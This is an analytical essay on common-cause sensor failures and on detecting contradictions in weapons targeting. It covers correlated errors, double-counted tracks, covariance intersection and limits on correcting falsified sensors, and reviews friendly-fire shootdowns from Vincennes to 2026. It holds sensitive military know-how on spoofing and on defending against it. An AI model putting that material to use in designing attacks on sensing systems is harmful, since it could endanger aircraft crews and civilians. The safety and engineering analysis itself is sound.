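Adding sensors can't reduce the failure rate below βp, the rate at which they all fail together. With a β of 10 per cent, about 80 per cent of failed votes happen because all three sensors failed together, so two more sensors barely help, and the designer would do better to look for the shared cause.

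Shared failures also make agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose one aircraft in 10,000 is hostile, and three classifiers each mislabel 1 per cent of aircraft. If their errors are independent, all three mislabel one harmless aircraft in a million, so an aircraft that all three label hostile has a 99 per cent chance of being hostile. If β, the share of each classifier's errors that is common to all three, is 10 per cent, all three mislabel about one harmless aircraft in 1,000. They then all label about ten harmless aircraft hostile for each aircraft that is hostile, and the chance drops to 9 per cent.

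β is hard to measure. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a scoring table that assigns sensors a value between 1 and 10 per cent, based on features such as physical separation and differences in design. To show with 95 per cent confidence that three sources, each with a 1 per cent failure rate, have a β below 1 per cent, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a shared failure. Trials also can't include a deception that an enemy hasn't yet invented.

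### Programs that make the same mistakes

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together. Each program had to process simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible threat.

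Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together in two of those cases.

In their published counts, a single program failed on average in about 700 cases per million, and at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed together in about 37. Voting therefore made failures about 19 times rarer. If the programs' errors had been independent, voting would have reduced failures to about one per million.

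Some of the programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can go wrong when the computer rounds numbers. But programs don't need to contain the same mistake to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others:

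P(both fail) = (average failure probability)² + variance of the difficulty

An input's difficulty is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 1 per cent of easy targets and 41 per cent of hard ones, and one target in ten is hard. Each is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall. Even if their errors on any given target are independent, both are wrong on 1.7 per cent of targets, almost seven times the 0.25 per cent that multiplying their overall error rates would give.

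Machine-learning models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Buying classifiers from two companies may therefore add less independence than a designer expects.

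Those models read text, but image networks show a similar pattern. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image-recognition networks tended to fail on the same pictures whatever their architecture, but their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would predict. A person who checks a camera classifier's label may therefore add more independent evidence than a second network would.

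Using a different type of sensor helps, but doesn't guarantee that the two sensors' errors will be independent. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues studied missed many of the same objects, because distant, small or partly hidden objects are hard for both to detect.

### Shared causes in the target picture

Weather can affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists rain, snow and dirt as problems for cameras, lidar and radar, although bad weather generally affects radar least. Fog affects cameras and lidar but not radar, so a camera and a lidar are poor checks on each other in fog. A low sun behind an aircraft can also dazzle both a camera and an infrared sensor. These conditions often make sensors miss the same object. If a weapon is about to fire at one aircraft, its sensors could all miss an airliner beside it.

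Sensors on the same vehicle usually share a heading reference. An error in that reference, like the one in Iran's account of the downing of flight 752, shifts all their bearings by the same amount, so it causes no disagreement between them.

A shared satellite navigation source can cause the same problem across a whole network. Suppose a false signal places a ship 500 metres too far east. Everything its sensors detect also appears 500 metres too far east on the map. The ship can still hit what it aims at, because the distances and directions from the ship are right. But an airliner inside a civilian air corridor may appear to be outside it. If the signal shifts several ships by the same amount, their tracks still match.

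Timing errors can also make sensors agree on a wrong position. If one processor delays all of a weapon's sensor data by 2 seconds and then stamps the data with the current time, every sensor will show an airliner 500 metres behind its true position. A correctly timed track from a source outside the weapon would expose the delay, unless that track passes through the same processor.

Calibration can copy an error from one sensor to another. Technicians may align an infrared sensor by matching its bearings to a radar's. If the radar is half a degree off, the infrared sensor will be too, and the more precisely they align it, the more closely the two sensors will agree on the wrong bearing. Aligning both to a landmark at a surveyed position avoids this.

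A backup sensor may not help if it runs the same software as the main one. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which flew in June 1996, carried two identical inertial units to measure its motion. The inquiry board's *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that both shut down because their software tried to convert a number too large for the format. The backup unit failed less than a tenth of a second before the main one, so the rocket had no working unit to switch to.

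### Faults that leave each sensor looking healthy

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* sorts faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" ones, which combine several causes. It notes that fusion software often assumes that faults in different sensors are independent. This is reasonable when, for example, direct sunlight blinds a camera but leaves a radar's range measurements intact. The assumption can fail for three of the categories:

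- **Calibration faults** shift everything a sensor reports. The images or echoes look normal, so a check on that sensor alone finds nothing wrong.
- **Software faults** corrupt or delay data before fusion. A camera that keeps sending its last good image produces a sharp, plausible picture of a scene that has changed.
- **Synergistic faults** can look like ordinary clutter. Heat may slightly deform a radar's casing and tilt its beam, and reflections from nearby surfaces can then create false targets that come and go with the temperature.

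The taxonomy suggests comparing sensors to detect calibration faults, and checking time stamps and frame order to detect software faults. For a weapon, the checks for software faults matter most when two sensors share a processor, because their outputs could freeze at the same moment and continue to match.

The researchers also released software with 94 routines that add simulated faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. The software can delay radar data by up to 2 seconds and camera or lidar data by up to 0.8 seconds. But it handles each sensor's recording separately and assigns at most one fault to each frame, so engineers who want to test a common-cause failure would themselves have to coordinate the faults across recordings.

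### Off-board tracks that repeat the weapon's own data

An off-board track may contain no new information. Suppose a missile battery sends its track of an aircraft to a ship that can't detect the aircraft, and the ship assigns its own track number and passes the track on. If the battery receives that track and treats it as independent, it counts its own measurements twice.

If the track has a standard deviation of 30 metres, combining it with its copy gives the same position but a claimed standard deviation of 30 ÷ √2, or 21 metres. If the battery sends out this improved track and it comes back again, the figure drops to 15 metres. After ten round trips it is below 1 metre, although nobody has made a new measurement and the typical error is still 30 metres. (For a moving aircraft, the uncertainty that a tracking filter adds over time would slow this down.)

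The false confidence then leads the battery to give new data too little weight. If another radar with a 30-metre error measures the aircraft, its reading gets only about 0.1 per cent of the weight. Suppose the reading is 120 metres from the track. The correct standard deviation of the difference is 42 metres, so the gap is 2.8 standard deviations and wouldn't trigger a three-sigma alarm. With the overconfident track, the gap counts as four standard deviations and triggers the alarm, which makes the new radar look faulty even though it is the only source with new information.

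Repeated identity reports can be dangerous because a battery may count copies of one report as independent evidence. Suppose its classifier gives a 75 per cent chance that an aircraft is hostile, or odds of 3 to 1, and two other platforms repeat the label without adding evidence of their own. If friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common and the battery treats all three reports as independent, it raises the odds to 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. The conflict coefficient K stays low because the copies support the same identity as the original, and an operator would see three platforms agree.

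Two tracks that agree too closely may be the same track reported twice. Independent tracks with 30-metre errors should typically differ by about 42 metres. To test for a repeat, the computer can make 20 independent comparisons, divide each difference by 42 metres, square the results and add them up. For independent tracks, the total should be about 20 and falls below 8.3 only once in a hundred cases, whereas an exact copy gives zero. The test is less useful when the ship has mixed the battery's data with some of its own. The total can also be low because two filters make the same error when an aircraft turns.

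Labelling each measurement with its origin would solve the problem more directly, because the battery could then remove its own data. Link 16 reduces repetition by making one platform at a time responsible for reporting each track, but that platform may have built the track using data from others.

### Covariance intersection

When the origin of the data is unknown, the battery can use covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann (1997) presented in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations*. If two tracks have positions x₁ and x₂ and covariance matrices P₁ and P₂, the combined track is

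P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that makes P smallest. The ordinary formula for independent tracks adds the two inverse matrices at full weight, while covariance intersection uses weights that add up to 1. Combining a track with its own copy therefore gives back the same track with the same uncertainty, so the standard deviation is still 30 metres after ten round trips.

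Two tracks can still improve each other if they are accurate in different directions. Suppose one has a standard deviation of 20 metres east–west and 200 metres north–south, and the other has the reverse. The formula for independent tracks gives about 20 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 28 metres, which is more cautious but much better than either track alone.

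Covariance intersection discards useful information when tracks really are independent. Two independent tracks, each with an uncertainty of 30 metres, could be combined into one with an uncertainty of 21 metres, but covariance intersection still gives 30. Its guarantee also holds only if neither input's stated uncertainty is too small. If another platform has already counted some data twice, the method carries that error into the combined track.

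A similar rule works for identities. Averaging the log odds instead of adding them keeps the repeated hostile label at 75 per cent, no matter how many times it comes back.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the leased aircraft's systems in flight before XL Airways Germany returned it to Air New Zealand. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, explained the causes in *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010).

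Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its three angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the cruise, leaving both stuck at nearly the same angle. The third still worked, but when its readings diverged from those of the other two, the flight control computers rejected it as faulty.

The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check the automatic stall protection, which relied on the frozen sensors and didn't activate. A separate stall warning sounded at close to the correct angle, so the BEA inferred that the third sensor was still working. The crew tried to recover but lost control.

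The two jammed sensors matched because they froze during steady flight, when both were showing roughly the correct value. Sensors that jammed at random angles would be unlikely to match. The basic beta-factor model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a shared cause affects all the sources. Here it affected two out of three, so the sensors did disagree, but the vote rejected the one that still worked.

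Other evidence could have identified the faulty pair. An aircraft that slows down in level flight needs a larger angle of attack to stay up, so two constant angle readings are inconsistent with a falling airspeed. The frozen readings had also stopped fluctuating. A weapon's software could look for the same signs, such as two sensors that report no change in an object's direction while the weapon is turning.

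### How many falsified sensors a system can handle

An enemy who falsifies sensor data can choose which errors agree. Researchers in secure state estimation study how many falsified sensors a system can tolerate in the worst case. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) explain the limit by analogy with error-correcting codes.

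Let θ be the largest number of sensors that the system can lose, whichever ones they are, and still work out the quantity it needs. Without noise, the system can always detect up to θ falsified sensors. To correct for *k* falsified sensors, meaning to recover the true value despite them, it needs

k < (θ + 1) ÷ 2

The sensors that remain after any 2*k* are removed must still be sufficient. The table applies this to radars that each measure range and to ships that each measure only a bearing. One radar can give a range, but fixing a position on a map takes at least two bearings.

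| Sensors | Falsified sensors the system can detect | Falsified sensors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 radars measuring range | 1 | 0 |
| 3 radars measuring range | 2 | 1 |
| 5 radars measuring range | 4 | 2 |
| 3 ships measuring bearings | 1 | 0 |
| 4 ships measuring bearings | 2 | 1 |
| 5 ships measuring bearings | 3 | 1 |

Two of the three sensors on Flight 888T gave wrong readings. That is few enough to detect the errors but too many to correct them, although the cause was ice rather than an attacker.

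Mishra and colleagues show why five sensors may not be enough to correct two false readings. In terms of bearings, suppose two possible target positions lie on the same line from ship 1, so its bearing fits both. The bearings from ships 2 and 3 point to one position, and those from ships 4 and 5 point to the other. An enemy has falsified the bearings from one of these pairs, but either explanation requires two false bearings, so the data can't show which position is correct.

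Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, draw the general conclusion that no method can reliably recover the true state when half or more of the sensors are under attack. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) disputes this and presents conditions under which correction is possible even then. It treats the competing explanations as involving the same limited set of sensors. That doesn't fit the case of two radars that report different ranges, where the first radar is wrong under one explanation and the second is wrong under the other. Unless there is some other reason to suspect one of them, the original limit applies.

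Noise makes the problem harder because it can mask a small falsification. Mishra and colleagues therefore guarantee only that they can find attacks that noticeably increase the error of the final estimate. Their method runs a Kalman filter on different groups of sensors and looks for a group whose measurements stay consistent with its filter's estimate for long enough. It works against an attacker who knows the system and the noise statistics, as long as the attacker can't predict future noise and doesn't switch to different sensors.

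This may take too long for a weapon in use. If five of 20 sensors may be false, there are 15,504 groups of 15 to check. Mishra and colleagues use a logic-based search to avoid testing every group, but each test still needs enough measurements to average out the noise.

None of these methods can help if the enemy falsifies the data from every relevant sensor so that it all matches. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated false objects that matched across camera and lidar data from recorded driving scenes, and the perception system accepted most of them as real. The study didn't involve a physical attack or a military system, but it shows that a match between two sensors doesn't prove that an object exists. A decoy that looks right to both sensors can produce such a match without interfering with either.

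### Restoring independence

A designer can start with each shared cause and look for a source that it doesn't affect.

| Shared cause | Sources that may still agree | Source that could contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Camera and lidar | Radar |
| Wrong heading reference | Radar and camera on the same vehicle | Track from another vehicle |
| False satellite position | Tracks from several ships | Bearing to a landmark at a surveyed position |
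| Similar training images | Two camera classifiers | Engine signature in the radar echo |
| Repeated track | Weapon's own track and an off-board copy | Original measurements from the other platform's radar |

Sensors that rely on different physics are less likely to fail together, because an error or deception that works on one may not work on another. A painted shape may fool a camera, but it won't reproduce an engine's signature in a radar echo. This advantage disappears if both sensors' data pass through the same faulty processor, so the data paths have to differ too. A separate path can be as simple as a second receiver with its own clock.

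The weapon can also test its sensors by changing its own motion. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, propose this for cases where an attacker falsifies several sensors together. Their method works in four steps:

1. The system divides its sensors into ones it trusts and ones it suspects.
2. It adds small movements to the planned ones, choosing them so that true and falsified readings should differ as much as possible.
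3. It uses the trusted sensors to calculate the range of readings that each suspected sensor could give if it were working.
4. If a suspected sensor's reading falls outside that range, the system identifies it as falsified.

The modeled attacker knows how the drone normally steers and invents sensor readings to match. When the drone adds movements that aren't part of its normal steering, the false readings gradually stop fitting its real motion.

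Tian and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a drone whose satellite navigation and lidar were both under attack. An ordinary chi-square test raised no alarm even though the drone drifted visibly off course. The researchers then added accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared, about a fifth of gravity. Against the weaker attack, the method flagged the satellite receiver after 1.7 seconds and the lidar after 4.6. Against the stronger one, it took 0.7 and 1.4 seconds. It worked in both cases even though the theory guaranteed success only with accelerations above 2.94 metres per second squared.

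The method depends on the trusted sensors, which in the simulation were an inertial unit and a barometer. If an attacker had also falsified those, the system would have compared one set of false readings with another. An attacker who could watch the drone's real movements might also be able to update the false readings in time.

A weapon can also test a target's position by moving. Suppose a munition's sensors place an object 5 kilometres ahead, and the munition moves 100 metres sideways. The object's bearing should change by about 20 milliradians. If the signal comes from a source 10 kilometres away, the bearing will change by only 10 milliradians. An infrared sensor with an error of 0.5 milliradians can easily measure the difference. A fixed gun can't make this test, though it could compare its bearings with those from another site.

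A physical decoy would pass a check for disagreement between sensors, because it really is where they place it. To detect the decoy, the weapon needs a sensor that measures something the decoy doesn't imitate, and the designer has to decide what that might be before the enemy builds the decoy.

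## What shootdown investigations show about ignored contradictions

When a military shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can often reconstruct what each source indicated in the minutes before the shot. For each case, we can ask whether any sources disagreed before the crew fired, whether the person who decided to fire could see the disagreement, and whether a rule to hold fire on disagreement would have stopped the shot.

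The lessons of shootdown investigations depend on separating missing evidence, such as an unanswered IFF query, from contradictory evidence, such as a friendly label on an object that another console shows as a missile. A rule based on disagreement between sensors reacts only to contradictions, so a crew or weapon that treats a missing reply as hostile can fire without triggering the rule.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

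In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it, and they survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni group that was attacking the carrier's strike group.

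The Navy released its 152-page investigation report in December 2025, with many conclusions redacted. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* both quote from it. TWZ also covers a briefing that unnamed Navy officers gave to journalists on the day of the release, and their statements are not necessarily findings of the investigation.

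The strike group began attacking Houthi targets at about 5 p.m. on 21 December (the report's times appear to be in UTC). The Link 16 data link went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. As aircraft returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets still in the air appeared on their displays as "unknown".

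The ship's combat information center changed shifts while the jets were returning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The new operators didn't know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The operators could therefore attribute the lack of a friendly reply to the aircraft rather than to their own faulty equipment.

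Watchstanders told the investigators that the IFF system intermittently kept showing old replies, failed to show encrypted Mode 5 replies, or failed to match IFF data to tracks from the ships' shared radar network. In the last case, a friendly reply could have reached the ship without affecting the label on the track. The published excerpts don't show which of these failures affected the two jets that night.

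| Evidence | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 outage of about three hours, and degraded performance for weeks | Missing | Investigation report |
| Mode 5 replies not displayed | Missing | Watchstanders, quoted in the report |
| Old IFF replies still on the display | Out of date | Watchstanders, quoted in the report |
| IFF data not matched to network tracks | Possibly a hidden contradiction | Watchstanders, quoted in the report |
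| Reduced coverage from the cruiser's main radar | Missing | TWZ, which doesn't specify report or briefing |
| Radar trouble on the E-2D early-warning aircraft | Missing | TWZ, which doesn't specify report or briefing |
| Friendly labels seen elsewhere in the strike group | Contradictory | Investigation report |
| Similar IFF problems on other ships | Missing or hidden | Officials' briefing |

The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A track that starts late has less history, so the crew would have had less chance to see where the jets had come from. But this doesn't explain why the crew changed an aircraft's classification from unknown to cruise missile, and neither Air Force Times nor TWZ reports which measurement or assumption led them to do so.

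The clearest contradiction came from outside the cruiser. At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal adviser noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly aircraft, on an object the group had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Gettysburg fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The published times are accurate only to the minute, so they don't show whether the friendly labels appeared before or just after the first launch.

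For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. Under US air defence terminology, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets, whereas "hold fire" also requires the crew to stop those missiles if it can. Most of the five minutes came after both launches, so the captain would have had only seconds to save the first jet with a quicker order. The delay still mattered because the cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet, though it didn't fire on that one.

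Comparing only the Gettysburg's own sensors might not have prevented either launch. If the radar showed an object and the IFF display showed nothing, no two reports conflicted. Comparing the cruiser's labels with those of the rest of the strike group could have stopped the second missile, and perhaps the first, provided the friendly labels arrived in time over a working link. A simpler safeguard would have been to mark IFF as unavailable once the crew knew it was unreliable. That wouldn't have identified the jets as friendly, but it would have stopped the crew from treating the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that they were hostile.

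According to The Washington Times, the investigators found that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly. They concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they blamed him most heavily. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, not enough forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16, so anyone who read only the summary would miss much of the sensor evidence.

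### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded radar and IFF data, so investigators could compare what the crew reported with what the sensors had measured.

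Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US inquiry. His *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the airliner climbed continuously from take-off, stayed within its assigned airway and transmitted a civilian transponder code. The missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. But shortly before the captain fired, an operator was calling out falling altitudes over an internal voice circuit.

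Another operator had reported a military IFF code associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings contained no such code from the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably left his IFF equipment set to the area around Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield, after the airliner had flown out of that area. He could then have mistaken a reply from a military aircraft on the ground for one from the airliner, which would be an association error.

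Fogarty concluded that after someone reported a military code, the operator who called out the altitudes had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". In a 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Kristen Dotterway described a technical factor that may have contributed. The airliner's track number changed when the computer recognised that the Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, were following the same aircraft. The old number then passed to a descending US Navy aircraft. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the Navy aircraft's altitudes instead of the airliner's.

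Before the captain fired, the ship's systems had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members said it was descending, but he was unlikely to notice the contradiction. His large displays didn't show altitude. Smaller screens showed it as a number without a rate of climb, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was rising. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large displays. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first regarding the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to engage it, and he was also directing the gunboat fight.

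Other evidence against the F-14 label was weaker. The ship detected no emissions from an F-14's radar, but a pilot can switch the radar off. Military aircraft can transmit civilian codes too, so the airliner's code didn't rule out a fighter. An officer in the combat information center suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him by raising a hand. The commanding officer of the Sides had already judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but that judgement didn't change the decision on the Vincennes.

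A program that compared the spoken altitudes with the radar track would have found the error quickly. An autonomous weapon would read the altitude directly, so it would never have received the false report of a descent. It could still assign the IFF code to the wrong aircraft. Querying the aircraft again at its current position before accepting a military identity would help prevent this. In this case, the F-14 code wouldn't have reappeared.

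The captain might have fired even without the two errors. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft used, it was approaching a ship in combat, and it hadn't answered radio warnings. Many of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner's crew couldn't hear, and the others didn't identify the flight clearly enough for its pilots to be sure the warnings were for them.

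### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots had misidentified the Black Hawks as Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq operated. An E-3 AWACS, an aircraft with a large radar and a team of controllers, was monitoring the zone. The Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (1994) describes contradictions in the fighters and on the AWACS.

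The day's orders specified one Mode I code for use inside the zone and a different one outside it. Mode I is an older, unencrypted form of IFF. The helicopter crews apparently didn't know they had to change codes, and they kept the outside code after crossing into the zone. The F-15 pilots queried the inside code and got no reply from the helicopters' transponders, which were set to the wrong code but may have been working perfectly.

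The pilots also tried the encrypted Mode 4. The lead pilot got a friendly indication for about the first second of one query, then nothing for the rest, and his later attempt also failed. The board couldn't determine why. Possible causes included a wrong selection in the F-15s, an equipment fault, wrongly loaded codes in the helicopters, overlapping replies and a blocked line of sight.

A brief friendly reply should count for far more than the missing replies that follow it. Suppose, as in the earlier IFF example, that friendly aircraft answer an encrypted query 90 per cent of the time and enemies produce a valid reply once in a thousand attempts. One valid reply multiplies the odds of a friend by 900 (0.9 ÷ 0.001), and one missing reply divides them by about 10 (0.999 ÷ 0.1). After one reply and two failures, the odds of a friend are still about nine times the odds before any query. This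 calculation assumes that the queries are independent and the first reply is genuine. A momentary indication could also come from interference or another aircraft, but the contradiction was a good reason to investigate further.

The AWACS controllers had better information. They had spoken to the helicopter crews that morning and put friendly labels on their displays. When the Black Hawks flew behind mountains and their signals faded, the computer kept moving the label along their last known course. A controller removed it about a minute before the lead F-15 pilot first reported a radar contact. The controller working with the fighters answered that he had nothing there. IFF signals from the helicopters then reappeared at the same location and were visible on the AWACS for several minutes before the shots. Nobody on board warned the pilots that the contacts might be friendly.

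The F-15 pilots then flew past the helicopters to identify them by sight. The Black Hawks had external fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds. The lead pilot called out two Hinds. His wingman replied only that he saw two helicopters, which confirmed the number but not the type. The AWACS controller acknowledged the Hind report without any evidence of his own. The lead pilot could have taken these replies as confirmation from two other sources, although only he had identified the helicopters as Hinds.

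A rule that compared the fighters' target with IFF signals on the AWACS would probably have prevented the shootdown. The lead pilot fired about eight minutes after first reporting the contact, and by then the friendly signals had been visible for long enough to check. Waiting would have done little harm, because the helicopters weren't attacking anyone. But the two crews shared their information by voice, so software would have needed a direct data connection between the aircraft to match a radar contact in one with an IFF signal in the other.

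### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

None of the three questions can yet be answered for two friendly-fire incidents during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In the first, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, and all six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and described attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time.

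The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed press reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have shot down the F-15Es. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets, but Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) described that report as uncorroborated. Binnie also reported that Iranian pilots had claimed on state television that their raid on a US base in Kuwait caused the confusion, but the claim comes from one side in the war and doesn't establish what the Kuwaiti pilot saw.

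CENTCOM's statement doesn't mention IFF, an obvious place to look for an explanation. A video circulating online seems to show the F/A-18 attacking at least one of the F-15Es from close enough to recognise it by eye, according to The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026). If the video is genuine, the pilot may have had visual evidence that contradicted a hostile label. There is no other public evidence that he did.

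Seven months later, there was still no official explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire without giving its cause.

In the other incident, on 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, CENTCOM said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", following several Iranian drone and missile threats. The pilot survived. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet and that a full investigation was under way. As of 7 December, CENTCOM had given no further details about the other aircraft (Geo News, *Pentagon says F-16 downed by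 another American aircraft after targeting error*, 2026).

"Incorrect targeting" could describe a wrong identity, a wrong association, a weapon that followed the wrong aircraft or a mistake by the crew. Sensors might have disagreed before some of these errors but not others, so the phrase doesn't establish that there was a contradiction to ignore.

### Contradictions outside the firing crew

In the three investigated US cases, the crews knew the aircraft's positions well enough to hit them. The errors concerned identity or, on the Vincennes, an operator's report of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Comparing positions from two radars might therefore have found nothing wrong. If Iran is right that the launcher was misaligned, Flight 752 was different, because the bearing itself was wrong.

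In each US case, people outside the firing crew also had better information or had judged the situation better. Staff elsewhere in the Gettysburg's strike group saw friendly labels, the captain of the Sides had dismissed the threat, and the AWACS displays showed the helicopters' IFF signals. An autonomous weapon that checked only its own sensors would lack this evidence too.

A check that includes outside reports depends on communications. A failed data link can cut off a friendly jet's reports of its own position and identity, as well as other ships' labels marking that jet as friendly. The weapon then loses the evidence that the aircraft is friendly and can't find out that someone else has that evidence. While the link is down, the lack of a disagreement alarm is no evidence that the target picture is right, because the sources that could contradict the weapon aren't connected.

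The human errors apply less directly to autonomous weapons, which won't mishear an altitude or become distracted after a shift change. But stale replies, reused track numbers and IFF data attached to the wrong aircraft could also affect software. Software could make such an error faster and more consistently than a crew, with no officer present to suggest that the target might be an airliner.

### What accident reports leave out

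Investigators study these engagements because they ended badly. They seldom write a comparable report when sources disagree and the crew correctly shoots down an enemy missile, or when someone notices a contradiction and cancels a shot. The accident reports therefore can't show how often sources disagree in ordinary operations, which determines how often a rule against firing when they disagree would stop a legitimate engagement.

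In the Gettysburg case, a Navy officer said at a briefing covered by TWZ that the IFF interoperability problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers, and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the sustained combat operations. Many of these ships may have had similar faults, but most of them didn't shoot at their own jets. The fault may have made a mistake more likely, but it doesn't predict one by itself. The Navy has not published how often the fault produced conflicting or missing identities on other ships.

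Air Force Times cites a chart in the investigation showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy forces. Suppose, for illustration, that ships had to respond to 200 real attacks and that a crew made one mistaken engagement in the same period. If sources disagreed before the mistaken engagement and before 10 per cent of the responses to real attacks, a rule that held fire on every disagreement would have stopped 21 engagements, 20 of them against real attacks. If sources disagreed in only 1 per cent of real attacks, the rule would have stopped three engagements, two of them against real attacks, but the report on the mistaken engagement would look the same.

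Three cases are also too few to estimate how often contradictions precede mistaken shots. They are not a random sample, and because the timing of the Gettysburg's blue tracks is uncertain, one of the three may not have involved a contradiction before firing. Even if all three did and the sample were random, the true proportion could plausibly be as low as 37 per cent, since at that rate three out of three would still occur about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

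Hindsight makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Investigators know the aircraft was an airliner, so they can pick out its climb and civilian code from the other information the crew had. The crew was also dealing with reports of a fighter, unanswered warnings and a gun battle. To fairly test a rule for flagging contradictions, engineers would have to set its thresholds without knowing which aircraft was friendly, then apply it to engagements with different outcomes.

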